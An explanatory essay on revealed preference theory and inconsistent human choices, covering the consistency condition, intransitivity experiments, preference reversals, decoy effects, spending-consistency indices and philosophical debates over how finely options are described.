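# Turning Inconsistent Human Choices into Preferences

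## What does it take for choices to reveal a preference?

A preference is a comparison between options, such as preferring tea to coffee. Economists, psychologists and philosophers use preferences to predict what people will do and to judge whether a change would make them better off. Nobody can observe a preference directly, so the theory of revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson began in 1938, sets out how to infer a ranking of the options from what people choose.

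The method requires a single ranking that explains all of a person's choices. Often there is none, because people choose differently when the wording of a question changes, when the other available options change, or for no visible reason. Whether people still have preferences when this happens, and how anyone could find out, depends on what counts as a preference.

### Options, menus and orderings

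An option is something a person can choose, and a menu is the set of options available on one occasion. For example, a traveller named Mira is deciding whether to spend a week off in the Alps (A), at the beach (B) or in the city (C). A full hotel or a cancelled flight can leave her with only two of these options, so there are four menus that give her a choice: {A, B}, {B, C}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}.

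A choice function specifies which option a person chooses from each menu. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, write c(M) for the option chosen from the menu M. The function does not include the person's reasons. It covers every menu, including those she will never face, so an observer usually knows only part of it.

An ordering is a ranking that is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, it puts one above the other or ties them. It is transitive if, whenever x ranks at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, x ranks at least as high as z. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as A ranking above B, B above C, and C above A.

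A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains the link to orderings with a sheet of lined paper. A person writes the options she likes better on higher rows and puts ties on the same row. She can place every option if her preferences are complete, and transitivity ensures that no option belongs on two rows. She can then number the rows however she likes, as long as higher rows get higher numbers. For three trips, the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 100, 7, −4 represent the same ordering. The numbers show only the order of the trips, not how much pleasure each gives or how much better one is than another.

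### Samuelson's proposal

In the theory that Jevons, Walras and Menger founded in the 1870s, utility was a quantity of felt pleasure, as Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization*. Economists of the 1930s and 1940s gave up the quantities and kept only the ranking of options. Samuelson thought this did not go far enough, and complained of "vestigial traces of the utility concept" in even the most modern work. He argued that if economists cannot know by introspection how utility behaves, they cannot know people's indifference curves that way either.

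His remedy was to start from choice. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* contrasts classical utility theory, which derives choice from preference, with revealed preference theory, which takes choice as primitive and treats the preference ordering as a formal representation of it. The core idea is that choices must be consistent, so a person who chooses A when B is available should choose B only when A is not available. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes a family of theories that share this starting point but otherwise differ sharply. The simplest of them deals with single choices from finite menus.

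### The consistency condition

When a person picks exactly one option from every menu, an ordering explains her choices if and only if whatever she chooses from a large menu, she also chooses from any smaller part of that menu that contains it. In symbols, if S is part of L and c(L) is in S, then c(S) = c(L). Rubinstein and Salant call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, and other authors call it property α. The economist Amartya Sen's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* repeats, is that if the world champion in some game is a Pakistani, he must also be the champion of Pakistan.

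A person's choices are rationalisable when some single ordering of the options always ranks her choice highest among those available. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) credits Sen with proving in 1971 that a choice function is rationalisable if and only if it satisfies the condition that a chosen option is still chosen when other options are removed. One direction is easy to show, because removing other options leaves her top-ranked option on top, so she still takes it.

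For the other direction, we rank x above y if she takes x from {x, y}. She takes something from every pair, so the ranking is complete. Suppose it contained a cycle, with x above y, y above z and z above x. Whichever option she took from {x, y, z}, she would take one of the other two over it in a pair, which the condition forbids. A complete ranking without ties or cycles of three is transitive, so this ranking is an ordering. The condition also implies that she takes her choice from a larger menu over each of that menu's other options in a pair, so her choice is the highest-ranked option on the menu.

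Mira makes these four choices:

- from the Alps and the beach, she picks the Alps: c({A, B}) = A
- from the beach and the city, she picks the beach: c({B, C}) = B
- from the Alps and the city, she picks the city: c({A, C}) = C
- from all three, she picks the Alps: c({A, B, C}) = A

She violates the condition once. She chooses the Alps from the full menu, so she should still choose the Alps when the beach is removed, but she chooses the city. Her choice from {A, B} satisfies the condition, which doesn't apply to {B, C} because that menu lacks the Alps. Any other choice from the full menu would also have led to a violation. If she had chosen the beach, her choice from {A, B} would have violated the condition, and if she had chosen the city, her choice from {B, C} would have. Her pairwise choices form a cycle, so she has no top-ranked option to choose.

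Rubinstein and Salant point out that when a person violates the condition, the order in which she makes her decisions matters. Mira buys the Alps trip if a travel agent shows her all three trips at once, but she buys the city trip if the agent first offers her the beach and, after she declines, asks her to choose between the Alps and the city.

Choices can also fail to reveal a preference without forming a cycle. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C and A over C, but picks B when all three are on offer. Her choices between pairs rank A first, B second and C third, but that ranking does not explain her choice from the full menu. The usual consistency axiom guarantees both that the relation inferred from choices is a proper ordering and that this ordering explains the choices. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (2023) separates these two conditions.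 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an everyday example. Erna, a polite dinner guest, takes nothing when offered the last apple in the basket or nothing, but takes the apple when an orange is also on offer. Her choices are hard to call irrational, and "an apple" and "the last apple" may well not be the same option.

### Why every menu matters

If we see only Mira's choices from the three pairs, and not her choice from the full menu, the condition has nothing to apply to, because any menu smaller than a pair offers only one option. She therefore passes, even though her choices still form a cycle.

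Economists mostly work with shopping data, in which prices determine the menu. A shopper who buys bundle x at prices p could have bought any bundle y that costs no more (p·y ≤ p·x), so the purchase ranks x at least as high as y. The weak axiom of revealed preference forbids direct contradictions between two such rankings, but not longer loops through several purchases. To rule those out, economists use the strong axiom, which covers chains of any length, or the generalised axiom, which does the same but allows for ties. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) uses the difference between the weak and generalised axioms to investigate how much transitivity matters in household purchases of many goods. With only two goods, the two axioms are equivalent.

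Laboratory experimenters can avoid the problem by presenting every menu. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) analyses such data on choices among four dresses and among five ponchos. If the choices from every menu are consistent, they identify exactly one ordering.

### How demanding consistency is

With three or more options, only a minority of possible choice functions are rationalisable. Three options form three pairs, each with two possible choices, and one menu of three, with three possible choices. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 choice functions. Each strict ordering (an ordering without ties) generates a different rationalisable choice function, and three options have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 strict orderings, so 6 of the 24 choice functions are rationalisable. Four options form six pairs, four menus of three and one menu of four, which makes 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 choice functions,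 of which 24 are rationalisable.

| Options | Menus with a real choice | Choice functions | Rationalisable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | all |
| 3 | 4 | 24 | 6 | 1 in 4 |
| 4 | 11 | 20,736 | 24 | 1 in 864 |
| 5 | 26 | 309,586,821,120 | 120 | about 1 in 2.6 billion |

Of the 18 choice functions on three options that fail, 12 have choices from pairs that fit a ranking, but the choice from the full menu conflicts with it. In the other six, including Mira's, the choices from pairs form a cycle.

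The last column is also the chance that someone who picks at random from every menu will look consistent. Passing the test with three options is therefore weak evidence of a preference, since a quarter of random choosers would pass. Passing it with five is very strong evidence that the choices aren't random. A person with a perfectly good ordering of four trips can slip on just one of the eleven menus in 17 ways, and 16 of them leave a set of choices that no ordering explains. The exception is a slip between her two least favourite trips, which looks like a different ordering. So someone can fail the test even when her choices are almost entirely orderly, and the test doesn't measure how far from orderly they are.

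Models of bounded rationality relax the standard by replacing full maximisation with simpler or more fallible procedures, so they explain more choice functions. But Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022) proved in *Bounded rationality is rare* that the share most of these models explain also shrinks towards zero as the number of options grows. If one of these models fits a person's choices over many options, it must also fit her choices over every smaller selection of them, and when there are many options, most choice functions contain at least one selection where the model does not fit.

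### What gambles add

An ordering of three trips leaves open whether the beach is nearly as good as the Alps or barely better than the city. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way to give that question a meaning, by letting the options be lotteries, with known probabilities of each outcome. They required four things of a person's preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
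- Transitivity: her comparisons contain no cycles.
- Continuity: if she ranks L above M and M above N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to her as M.
- Independence: she prefers L to M if and only if she prefers a chance p of L to the same chance p of M, where the remaining probability leads to the same thing in both cases.

If her preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by probability. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, like a temperature scale.

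Suppose a friend of Mira's ranks the Alps above the beach and the beach above the city. We set the utility of the Alps at 1 and of the city at 0. We then offer him either the beach for certain or a ticket that gives him the Alps with probability p and the city otherwise, and vary p until he is indifferent between the two. If that happens at p = 0.7, the beach has utility 0.7, so going from the city to the beach adds more than twice as much utility (0.7) as going from the beach to the Alps (0.3).

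The added axioms are open to dispute. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of a man who prefers $100 to $10, and $10 to slow fatal torture. Continuity implies that he would give up the $10 for a gamble between $100 and the torture if the torture were unlikely enough, but it is not obvious that refusing would be irrational. Independence has drawn even more criticism. Mira's case does not yet depend on these disputes. A certain trip is a lottery with probability 1, so her cycle already violates transitivity, and she has no utility function of either kind.

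### A pattern in choice or a state of mind

Rubinstein and Salant distinguish two things that economists call preferences. A person's behavioural preferences are the ranking under which she chooses the highest-ranked option available. Her mental preferences are her attitudes towards the options, which she can hold even about things she will never choose between, such as the seasons. The standard economic approach assumes that the two coincide. Some economists go further and drop the mental sense; Gul and Pesendorfer wrote in 2008 that in the standard approach "the terms 'utility maximization' and 'choice' are synonymous".

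The behavioural sense is attractive because anyone can check it against what people do. But even when someone's choices are perfectly consistent, the preference inferred from them may not match the mental one. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person who, because of a fault in how he decides, always picks what he likes least. His choices satisfy the consistency condition, but the ordering that explains them is the reverse of his real preferences. In a more ordinary case, someone receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order and picks A. An observer concludes that she prefers candidate A, but she ignored what was in the files and took the one on top.

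Choices also depend on beliefs, which can keep them from revealing preferences. In an example from *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. He could in fact have eloped with her, so if choice defines preference, he preferred death to eloping with her. A defender of that definition can reply that economists use "preference" as a technical term, defined by choice, that need not match ordinary speech. The chapter answers that economists do not consistently define it by choice. When shares in private prisons rose after Donald Trump's election, economists explained the rise by investors' beliefs and their preference for higher returns, but investors cannot choose a higher return directly. Defining preference by what people *would* choose does not help, because hypothetical choices are no easier to observe than states of mind.

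These objections seem decisive when the goal is to say what would be good for someone. They are much weaker when we only want to predict what she will choose from the next menu, for which a behavioural ordering, if there is one, may be enough.

On the behavioural view, Mira has no ordering and there is nothing more to find. In the mental sense, she may have an ordering and have slipped once, she may have none, or she may be following a rule. Rubinstein and Salant describe a rule that produces exactly her pattern. Under it, she first crosses out any trip that another trip on the menu beats on both price and weather, then compares what is left. Suppose the beach beats the city on both, and in the second step she chooses the Alps over the beach and the city over the Alps. From the full menu, she crosses out the city and takes the Alps. Without the beach, the city stays on the list and she takes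 it. All four of her choices follow from the rule, but her choosing the Alps over the beach does not show that she would choose them over everything the beach beats.

### Indifference and incompleteness

Mira might also be indifferent between the Alps and the city, or she might be unable to compare them. If she is indifferent, she judges them equally good, and they share a row on the lined paper. Her preferences are incomplete if she can't judge either one better or the two equally good. Sometimes a person just hasn't thought enough about the options and could compare them after more reflection. In harder cases, the options differ in ways that she can't put on a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between the destruction of the pyramids in Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

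A choice function gives exactly one option for every menu, so it cannot record that someone is indifferent between options or unable to compare them. A traveller who is indifferent between all three trips has an ordering in which they all tie, but if she chooses at random from each menu, three times in four her choices will match no strict ordering. Economists allow for ties by letting the function return several acceptable options, but this still does not distinguish indifference from an inability to compare.

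A small improvement to one option can help distinguish indifference from incomparability. Suppose Mira finds both the Alps and the city acceptable, and the agent adds a free breakfast to the Alps. If she was indifferent, she should now choose the Alps. If she still cannot decide, the trips were probably incomparable for her, because a breakfast would not help her make a comparison she could not make before. The test assumes that she values the breakfast, which an observer would have to know already.

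If preferences are defined strictly by behaviour, they cannot be incomplete, since people always do something when they face a menu, and whatever they do counts as their preference. That is a serious drawback if incomplete preferences are common and lead to inconsistent choices. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) cites an experiment by Nielsen and Rigotti in which many subjects showed incomplete preferences, and subjects made more inconsistent choices when the experimenters forced them to choose.

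## How inconsistent are people's choices?

Mira's cycle is invented, but psychologists have produced similar cycles in the laboratory, along with several other kinds of inconsistency. It is harder to establish how common cycles are, because people also change their minds between occasions, and averaging their choices over those occasions can make the changes look like a cycle.

### Cycles among gambles

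In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce cycles. Earlier experiments had found no significant ones, so he started from a rule of thumb that would generate them. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by three points or less, he hires the more experienced one. Otherwise he hires the higher scorer. If three applicants score 120, 122 and 124, and the lower scorers have more experience, he prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. But he prefers the third to the first, because their scores differ by four points.

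Tversky built five gambles that invite the same rule:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring gambles therefore looked almost equally likely to pay, and Tversky expected some people to choose the one with the larger prize. The difference in probability between a and e was obvious, so he expected the same people to choose e, which was more likely to pay.

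He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who leaned towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each made all ten comparisons 20 times, mixed with irrelevant gambles so that they would not remember their earlier answers. One participant chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but chose e over a in 85%.

Since nobody answered the same way every time, Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the participant chose it more than half the time. He then tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who usually chooses x over y and y over z also usually chooses x over z. Six of the eight participants violated it, five of them significantly by his test. One explained that he went by the payoff when the gambles were close and by the probability when they were far apart. When Tversky described transitivity to the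 participants, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

The pattern depended on the spacing of the gambles. In a new group of 36 students, 13 showed it with the original set, but only 6 did when Tversky widened the gaps in probability, and 8 when he narrowed the gaps in prize money.

### When a changing mind looks like a cycle

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that Tversky and others with similar results confused variability with inconsistency. They imagine a student who repeatedly offers his advisor a choice of two meeting places. She always picks the one nearest to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Over the week, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of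 the time. This is a cycle by Tversky's criterion, but her ordering is transitive on each day, and the cycle appears only when the student combines the days. The same can happen in elections, where three voters with transitive rankings can form majorities that prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore let a person's ordering change from trial to trial, in any proportions, as long as she always has one. This may sound too permissive to test, but it restricts what she can do. If x ranks above y on 90% of trials, and y above z on 90%, both must hold together on at least 80%. On all of those trials x ranks above z, so she must choose x over z at least 80% of the time. In general, writing P(x, y) for the proportion of trials on which she chooses x over y,

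P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

With up to five options, choice proportions fit the model if and only if they satisfy every inequality of this form. Tversky's participant chose a over d in 45% of trials and d over e in 85%, so the model requires a over e in at least 30%, or six trials out of 20. The participant chose a over e in only three. This is one of six violations in the participant's data, all of them small. If the model were true, sampling variation would still produce a misfit this large about a third of the time.

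Tversky selected his eight participants for their tendency to cycle, yet only one departs significantly from the model. Regenwetter and colleagues also point out that his original test used the wrong statistical distribution. When Iverson and Falmagne corrected the test in 1985, only one violation of weak stochastic transitivity remained significant.

They then ran the experiment again with 18 students they had not screened. The students chose among updated versions of Tversky's gambles, a second set of cash gambles that all had the same expected value, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and coffees. The model fitted the choices of all 18 students in the set with other prizes and 17 of the 18 in each cash set. It failed to fit the same student in both cash sets.

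Their test assumes that every answer follows a strict ordering, so participants are never indifferent and never make mistakes. It also treats the answers as independent draws from a fixed distribution of orderings, which is why the experimenters mixed distracting gambles with the real ones. *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences* (Regenwetter and Davis-Stober, 2012) supports a similar model in which orderings can contain ties.

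These results also show that counting cycles is misleading. The student who failed the test produced 29 cyclic triples of choices with the first set of cash gambles and 46 with the second, while another student produced 55 and passed. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticize a brain-imaging study on related grounds. The study identified intransitive participants with its own index, which they say was not based on any model of choice. Even after brain injury, unstable preferences need not be cyclic. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (2022) reports this result for people with damage to a frontal area of the brain, using the same test.

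But a good fit does not prove that people have orderings. Suppose the advisor's preferences were cyclic. On two days out of three, she preferred the alumni centre to the library, the library to the coffee shop and the coffee shop to the alumni centre, and on the third day she had the reverse preferences. Her choice proportions would be the same as before, so no test based on them could tell the two cases apart. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that some mixture of intransitive preferences might explain their data, though they think the simpler model deserves priority.

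To separate the cases, an experimenter has to look at the combinations of answers a person gives. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum contrasts the changing-orderings model with one in which a person has a single true set of preferences throughout a block of trials and makes random errors. Under the second model, a cycle that recurs across blocks is evidence of a cyclic preference, even if the overall proportions show no sign of one.

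Some lotteries do seem to produce real cycles. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) used the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox, in which the first of three lotteries will probably pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. For example, suppose lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7, with each prize equally likely. All three pay 5 on average, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible combinations. Someone who always picks the lottery that will probably pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna found that a cycle can be the most common pattern of choice over such lotteries, even after they considered explanations based on changing but transitive preferences.

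So cycles do occur, but they seem to be uncommon outside material designed to produce them. Other inconsistencies are much easier to find.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

One bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94. Psychologists call the safer one the P bet, for probability, and the riskier one the $ bet.

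Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between bets like these and later to price each bet separately. Across three experiments with 261 male undergraduates, people who had chosen the P bet often put a higher price on the $ bet. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the $ bet higher every time they had chosen the P bet. The experiments varied in whether participants named a selling price or a buying price, and whether they played the bets for real or earned an hourly wage.

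A reversal of this kind amounts to a cycle. Suppose someone chooses the P bet over the $ bet, but prices the P bet at $3.50 and the $ bet at $5. If she priced them honestly, she values the $ bet as much as $5, prefers $5 to $3.50, and values $3.50 as much as the P bet. So she ranks the $ bet above the P bet, even though she chose the P bet.

Day-to-day changes in how she orders the two bets do not easily explain this, because they should produce the same mixture of orderings whether she was choosing or pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the difference to how people work out a price, which is to start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. A $16 prize therefore pulls the price up, while the probability of winning carries more weight in a direct choice. Asking for a price acts as a frame because it changes the ranking without changing the bets.

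Many economists suspected that the effect would vanish under proper controls. David Grether and Charles Plott tested a long list of possible explanations for it in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), including that people don't bother to think when little is at stake. Participants who chose the P bet priced the $ bet higher 56% of the time when they were paid a flat fee, and 70% of the time when their answers affected how much they were paid. Collins and James (2015) also conclude that the effect survived Grether and Plott's changes in method.

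The way experimenters elicit prices may be a weakness. In the usual procedure, devised by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, a participant names the lowest price at which she would sell the bet, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells at the offer. Otherwise she plays the bet. She does best by naming her true value, but she may not see why. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) compared choices and valuations inside and outside markets, and varied the incentives, repetition and feedback. According to Collins and James, Grether and Cox made reversals less frequent. People can therefore become more consistent in the right setting, but monetary incentives alone did not make them so.

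### Adding a worse option

Under the consistency condition in the theory of choice functions, removing an option nobody wants should not change what people choose. Experiments with decoys test this directly. A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one other option on the menu but not clearly worse than the rest.

In *Choice in Context* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Tversky let 106 people choose between $6 and an elegant Cross pen, and 36% took the pen. Another 115 people had a less attractive pen as a third option. Only 2% chose it, but the share taking the Cross pen rose to 46%.

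Each person faced only one menu, so the experiment cannot show that any individual broke the condition. But if both groups had the same mix of orderings, the Cross pen's share could not have risen, because everyone who ranks it first among three options also ranks it above the cash when the third option is missing. The model that lets orderings vary from trial to trial can't explain such a rise either, unless the extra pen changes the orderings. The evidence from this one experiment is modest, because a ten-point difference is only about one and a half standard errors with groups of this size. Butler and Pogrebna found further evidence with lotteries, where participants' choices changed systematically as the menu grew or shrank.

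### Grading inconsistency in spending

Laboratory choices between two gambles either fit an ordering or don't, but with spending data, economists can also measure how much money an inconsistency involves. They start from Sydney Afriat's 1967 proof that a finite set of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom of revealed preference if and only if some continuous utility function explains them all and assigns a higher number to any bundle that contains more.

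Suppose a buyer of two goods faces prices of 2 and 1 and buys the bundle (4, 2), meaning four units of the first good and two of the second. She spends 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10, while the bundle (2, 4) would have cost 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8. Later the prices are 1 and 2, and she buys (2, 4) for 10 when (4, 2) would have cost 8. Each time, she could have bought the other bundle and had money left over. Her first purchase therefore implies that she strictly prefers (4, 2) to (2, 4), and her second implies the opposite, so no utility function of Afriat's kind explains both.

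Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how far we must shrink her budgets to remove the contradiction. We pick a number e between 0 and 1 and count a bundle as a rejected alternative only if it cost no more than e times what she spent. At e = 0.9 the limit is 9, and since the other bundle cost 8, the contradiction remains. At e = 0.8 the limit is exactly 8. Her purchases now imply only that she likes each bundle at least as much as the other, which is possible if she likes them equally. Her index is 0.8 because that is the largest e that removes the contradiction.

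We can check this with a utility function that gives the bundle (x, y) the smaller of 2x + y and x + 2y. Both of her bundles get 8, and no bundle that costs 8 or less at either set of prices gets more.

An index of 1 means that the purchases are fully consistent. An index of 0.8 means that she may be wasting up to a fifth of her spending, since 8 could have bought her the same level of utility as the 10 she spent. It might also mean that she cannot tell similar bundles apart. Economists have devised other measures, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, use three of them alongside Afriat's. This buyer does differently on each:

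| Index | What it measures | This buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cost efficiency | the largest fraction of each budget at which the contradictions disappear | 0.8 |
| Houtman–Maks | the largest share of purchases that are consistent with one another | 0.5 |
| Money pump | the share of her spending that a trader could extract | 0.2 |
| Minimum cost | the cheapest way to break every cycle, as a share of spending | 0.1 |

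The money pump figure comes from a hypothetical trader who buys each bundle when it costs 8 and sells it to her when it costs 10. He makes 4 on her total spending of 20.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a benchmark. A shopper whose budgets barely overlap will score well whatever she buys, because few of her purchases can contradict each other. Researchers therefore compare real scores with those of simulated shoppers who choose at random from the same budgets.

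### Is consistency a stable trait?

Some economists treat a high score as a sign that a person makes good decisions, and have linked such scores to differences in wealth. If they are right, someone who is consistent in one setting should tend to be consistent in others. Chen and colleagues tested this using 24 months of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. The same people made 22 decisions in an experiment, each time dividing 100 tokens between two accounts. The tokens were worth different amounts in the two accounts, and each account had a 50% chance of paying out.

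The average efficiency score was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. In the experiment, 28% of people had no violations, compared with 16% in the supermarket. When choices were simulated at random, only 1.5% of participants and 6.2% of shoppers scored above 0.9. However, the correlation between a person's scores in the two settings was close to zero on all four indices.

Scores from different tasks agreed better when people did them all in the laboratory. In three tasks, another 302 customers divided tokens between two risky accounts, tokens between themselves and a stranger, and a food budget between ham and tomatoes. The correlation was 0.41 between the risky and social tasks, 0.31 between the risky and food tasks, and 0.25 between the social and food tasks. Within the supermarket, correlations across types of food and across years were lower, between −0.05 and 0.19.

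Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may consist of several skills. The near-zero correlation may also arise partly because supermarket scores are a poor measure of individual consistency. The researchers had to construct each customer's budget from monthly totals and average prices, and tastes changed with the seasons. They also compared each person's actual choices with versions in which her spending shares were shuffled at random among her budgets. In the experiment, 77% of people scored convincingly higher on their actual choices, but only 23% did in the supermarket. Much of the high supermarket score of 0.946 probably comes from customers buying a similar mix of food every month, whatever the prices. The near-zero correlation is therefore a strong reason not to treat one laboratory score as a measure of general competence, but only weak evidence that no general competence exists.

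Treating everything that a model fails to explain as error is also risky. *What Does Structural Noise Measure?* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi, 2026) examines portfolio choices from four studies and argues that the "noise" economists estimate can contain systematic behaviour that their chosen type of utility function cannot represent. A person who follows a definite rule may therefore look careless to an economist who has fitted the wrong model.

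### Do people retrieve their preferences or construct them?

All these experiments assume that people already have preferences before anyone asks about them. Many psychologists doubt this and think people construct many of their preferences when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. Preference reversals are an obvious example, since asking people for a price draws their attention to the prize, and starting from the prize leads them to a different ranking.

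Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported a more striking case in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. The arbitrary digits had a large effect on the stated maximums. For a cordless keyboard, students with digits in the top fifth would pay at most $56 on average, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

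At the same time, nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Chen and colleagues cite the paper to show that arbitrary anchors can sway people who still respond sensibly to differences in price, quantity and quality. An observer who saw only one student's offers might infer an orderly set of values and not suspect that an arbitrary anchor had influenced the dollar amounts. The size of the effect is open to question, because Maniadis, Tufano and List found a much weaker one in 2014 when they repeated another of the paper's experiments, in which people named their price for listening to an unpleasant noise.

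Plott defends a version of the traditional view, which he calls the discovered preference hypothesis. He holds that people have underlying preferences but need practice and reflection to discover them, so inconsistency should fade with experience. Some evidence supports this. Grether and Cox made reversals less common, and Chen and colleagues found that the average efficiency score rose from 0.967 in the first half of their risk experiment to 0.981 in the second.

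People can also become more consistent by settling on a rule. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by de Clippel and others in which participants whose choices looked like utility maximisation were often following rules of thumb. In their own data, about a quarter of participants kept choosing near the middle when the two prices were similar. Participants who did this in the risky task were more than twice as likely as the others to do it in the social task.

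A more telling test would be to give people different anchors and plenty of practice, then compare the values they end up with. The effect of the anchor should wear off if people are discovering preferences they already had, but if they are constructing their preferences, each person should become consistent around the anchor she was given. Markets complicate the test because a trader who sees other people's prices may be learning what a bet is worth to her or may just be copying them.

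## Does describing the options more finely remove the inconsistency?

To find an inconsistency, an experimenter has to assume that a person faced the same option more than once. Tversky could detect a cycle only because he treated gamble a as the same option whether he offered it next to b or next to e. If a participant saw it as a different option in each pair, she did not contradict herself. An observer who describes the options in more detail may therefore find an ordering where there seemed to be none.

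Mira chooses the Alps (A) over the beach (B), the beach over the city, and the city over the Alps. Offered all three, she chooses the Alps. Suppose we split the city into two options. C₁ is a week in the city when the Alps are the only alternative, and C₂ is a week in the city when the beach is available. The full menu includes the beach, so the city counts as C₂ there. The ordering C₁, A, B, C₂, from best to worst, now explains all four choices without a cycle.

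This may describe her accurately. Perhaps she would spend a week in the city regretting that she wasn't at the beach, but only if she could have gone there. But her choices can't confirm the whole ordering. C₁ never appears on a menu with C₂ or with the beach, so she could never face two of the ordering's six comparisons.

### When a finer description is right

Amartya Sen helped to establish the consistency condition, but in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) he concludes that we can't tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In his best-known example, a dinner guest, like Erna, politely leaves the last apple in the basket, but would have taken one if there had been two. If x is taking nothing, y is taking the first apple and z is taking the second, then c({x, y}) = x and c({x, y, z}) =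 y. This violates the condition, because she chooses y from the larger menu but refuses it when we remove z. Yet taking the last apple deprives the other guests and taking one of two does not, so it makes sense to treat them as different options.

Manners can produce a cycle like Mira's. A guest chooses a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when he has to choose between the two apples and his host will eat the other, he takes the small one.

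Other people care about how an option came to be available. Dietrich and List's *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016) describes a professor who votes for a university reform if the dean and president followed the proper procedure, and against the same reform if they did not. A menu can also carry information. In an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner picks chicken when a restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but picks steak when it also offers frog's legs. He may take the frog's legs as a sign that the kitchen can cook a good steak.

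Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, argues that Sen's examples look inconsistent only because the descriptions omit facts the person is using. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake will take the smaller of two slices. If an even larger slice is added, he takes the one he refused before. If we describe each slice by its rank in size, he makes the same choice every time. Neumann thinks the description needs only facts like this, not the norm that makes them matter. But every slice has countless other features, such as its distance from the edge of the plate. To know that the rank belongs in the description and the distance doesn't, we have to know what rule he is following, which is the kind of outside information Sen had in mind.

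### When every choice becomes consistent

An observer can refine the options much further than manners require. Suppose we attach the whole menu to every option, so that the city chosen from {A, C}, from {B, C} and from {A, B, C} counts as three options. Three trips then become nine options, two from each pair and three from the full menu, and each appears on exactly one menu. The consistency condition only restricts options that appear on several menus, so it never applies. We can then explain any choices by giving utility 1 to whatever the person takes from each menu and 0 to everything else.

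If we include the menu in the description of each option, all 24 choice functions on three options become rationalisable, up from 6, as do all 20,736 on four. If we also include the date, a person can choose differently from the same menu on Monday and Tuesday without being inconsistent.

We learn nothing about people by describing the options more finely in this way. The same construction works for someone who chooses her holidays by rolling a die, and we can't use it to predict what she would choose from a menu she has not yet faced.

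### Broome's answer

The philosopher John Broome uses this difficulty to attack a view inspired by David Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference can be irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratch on your little finger. An extreme Humean adds no further restriction, while a moderate Humean holds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, including cycles. Modern economics broadly takes the moderate view.

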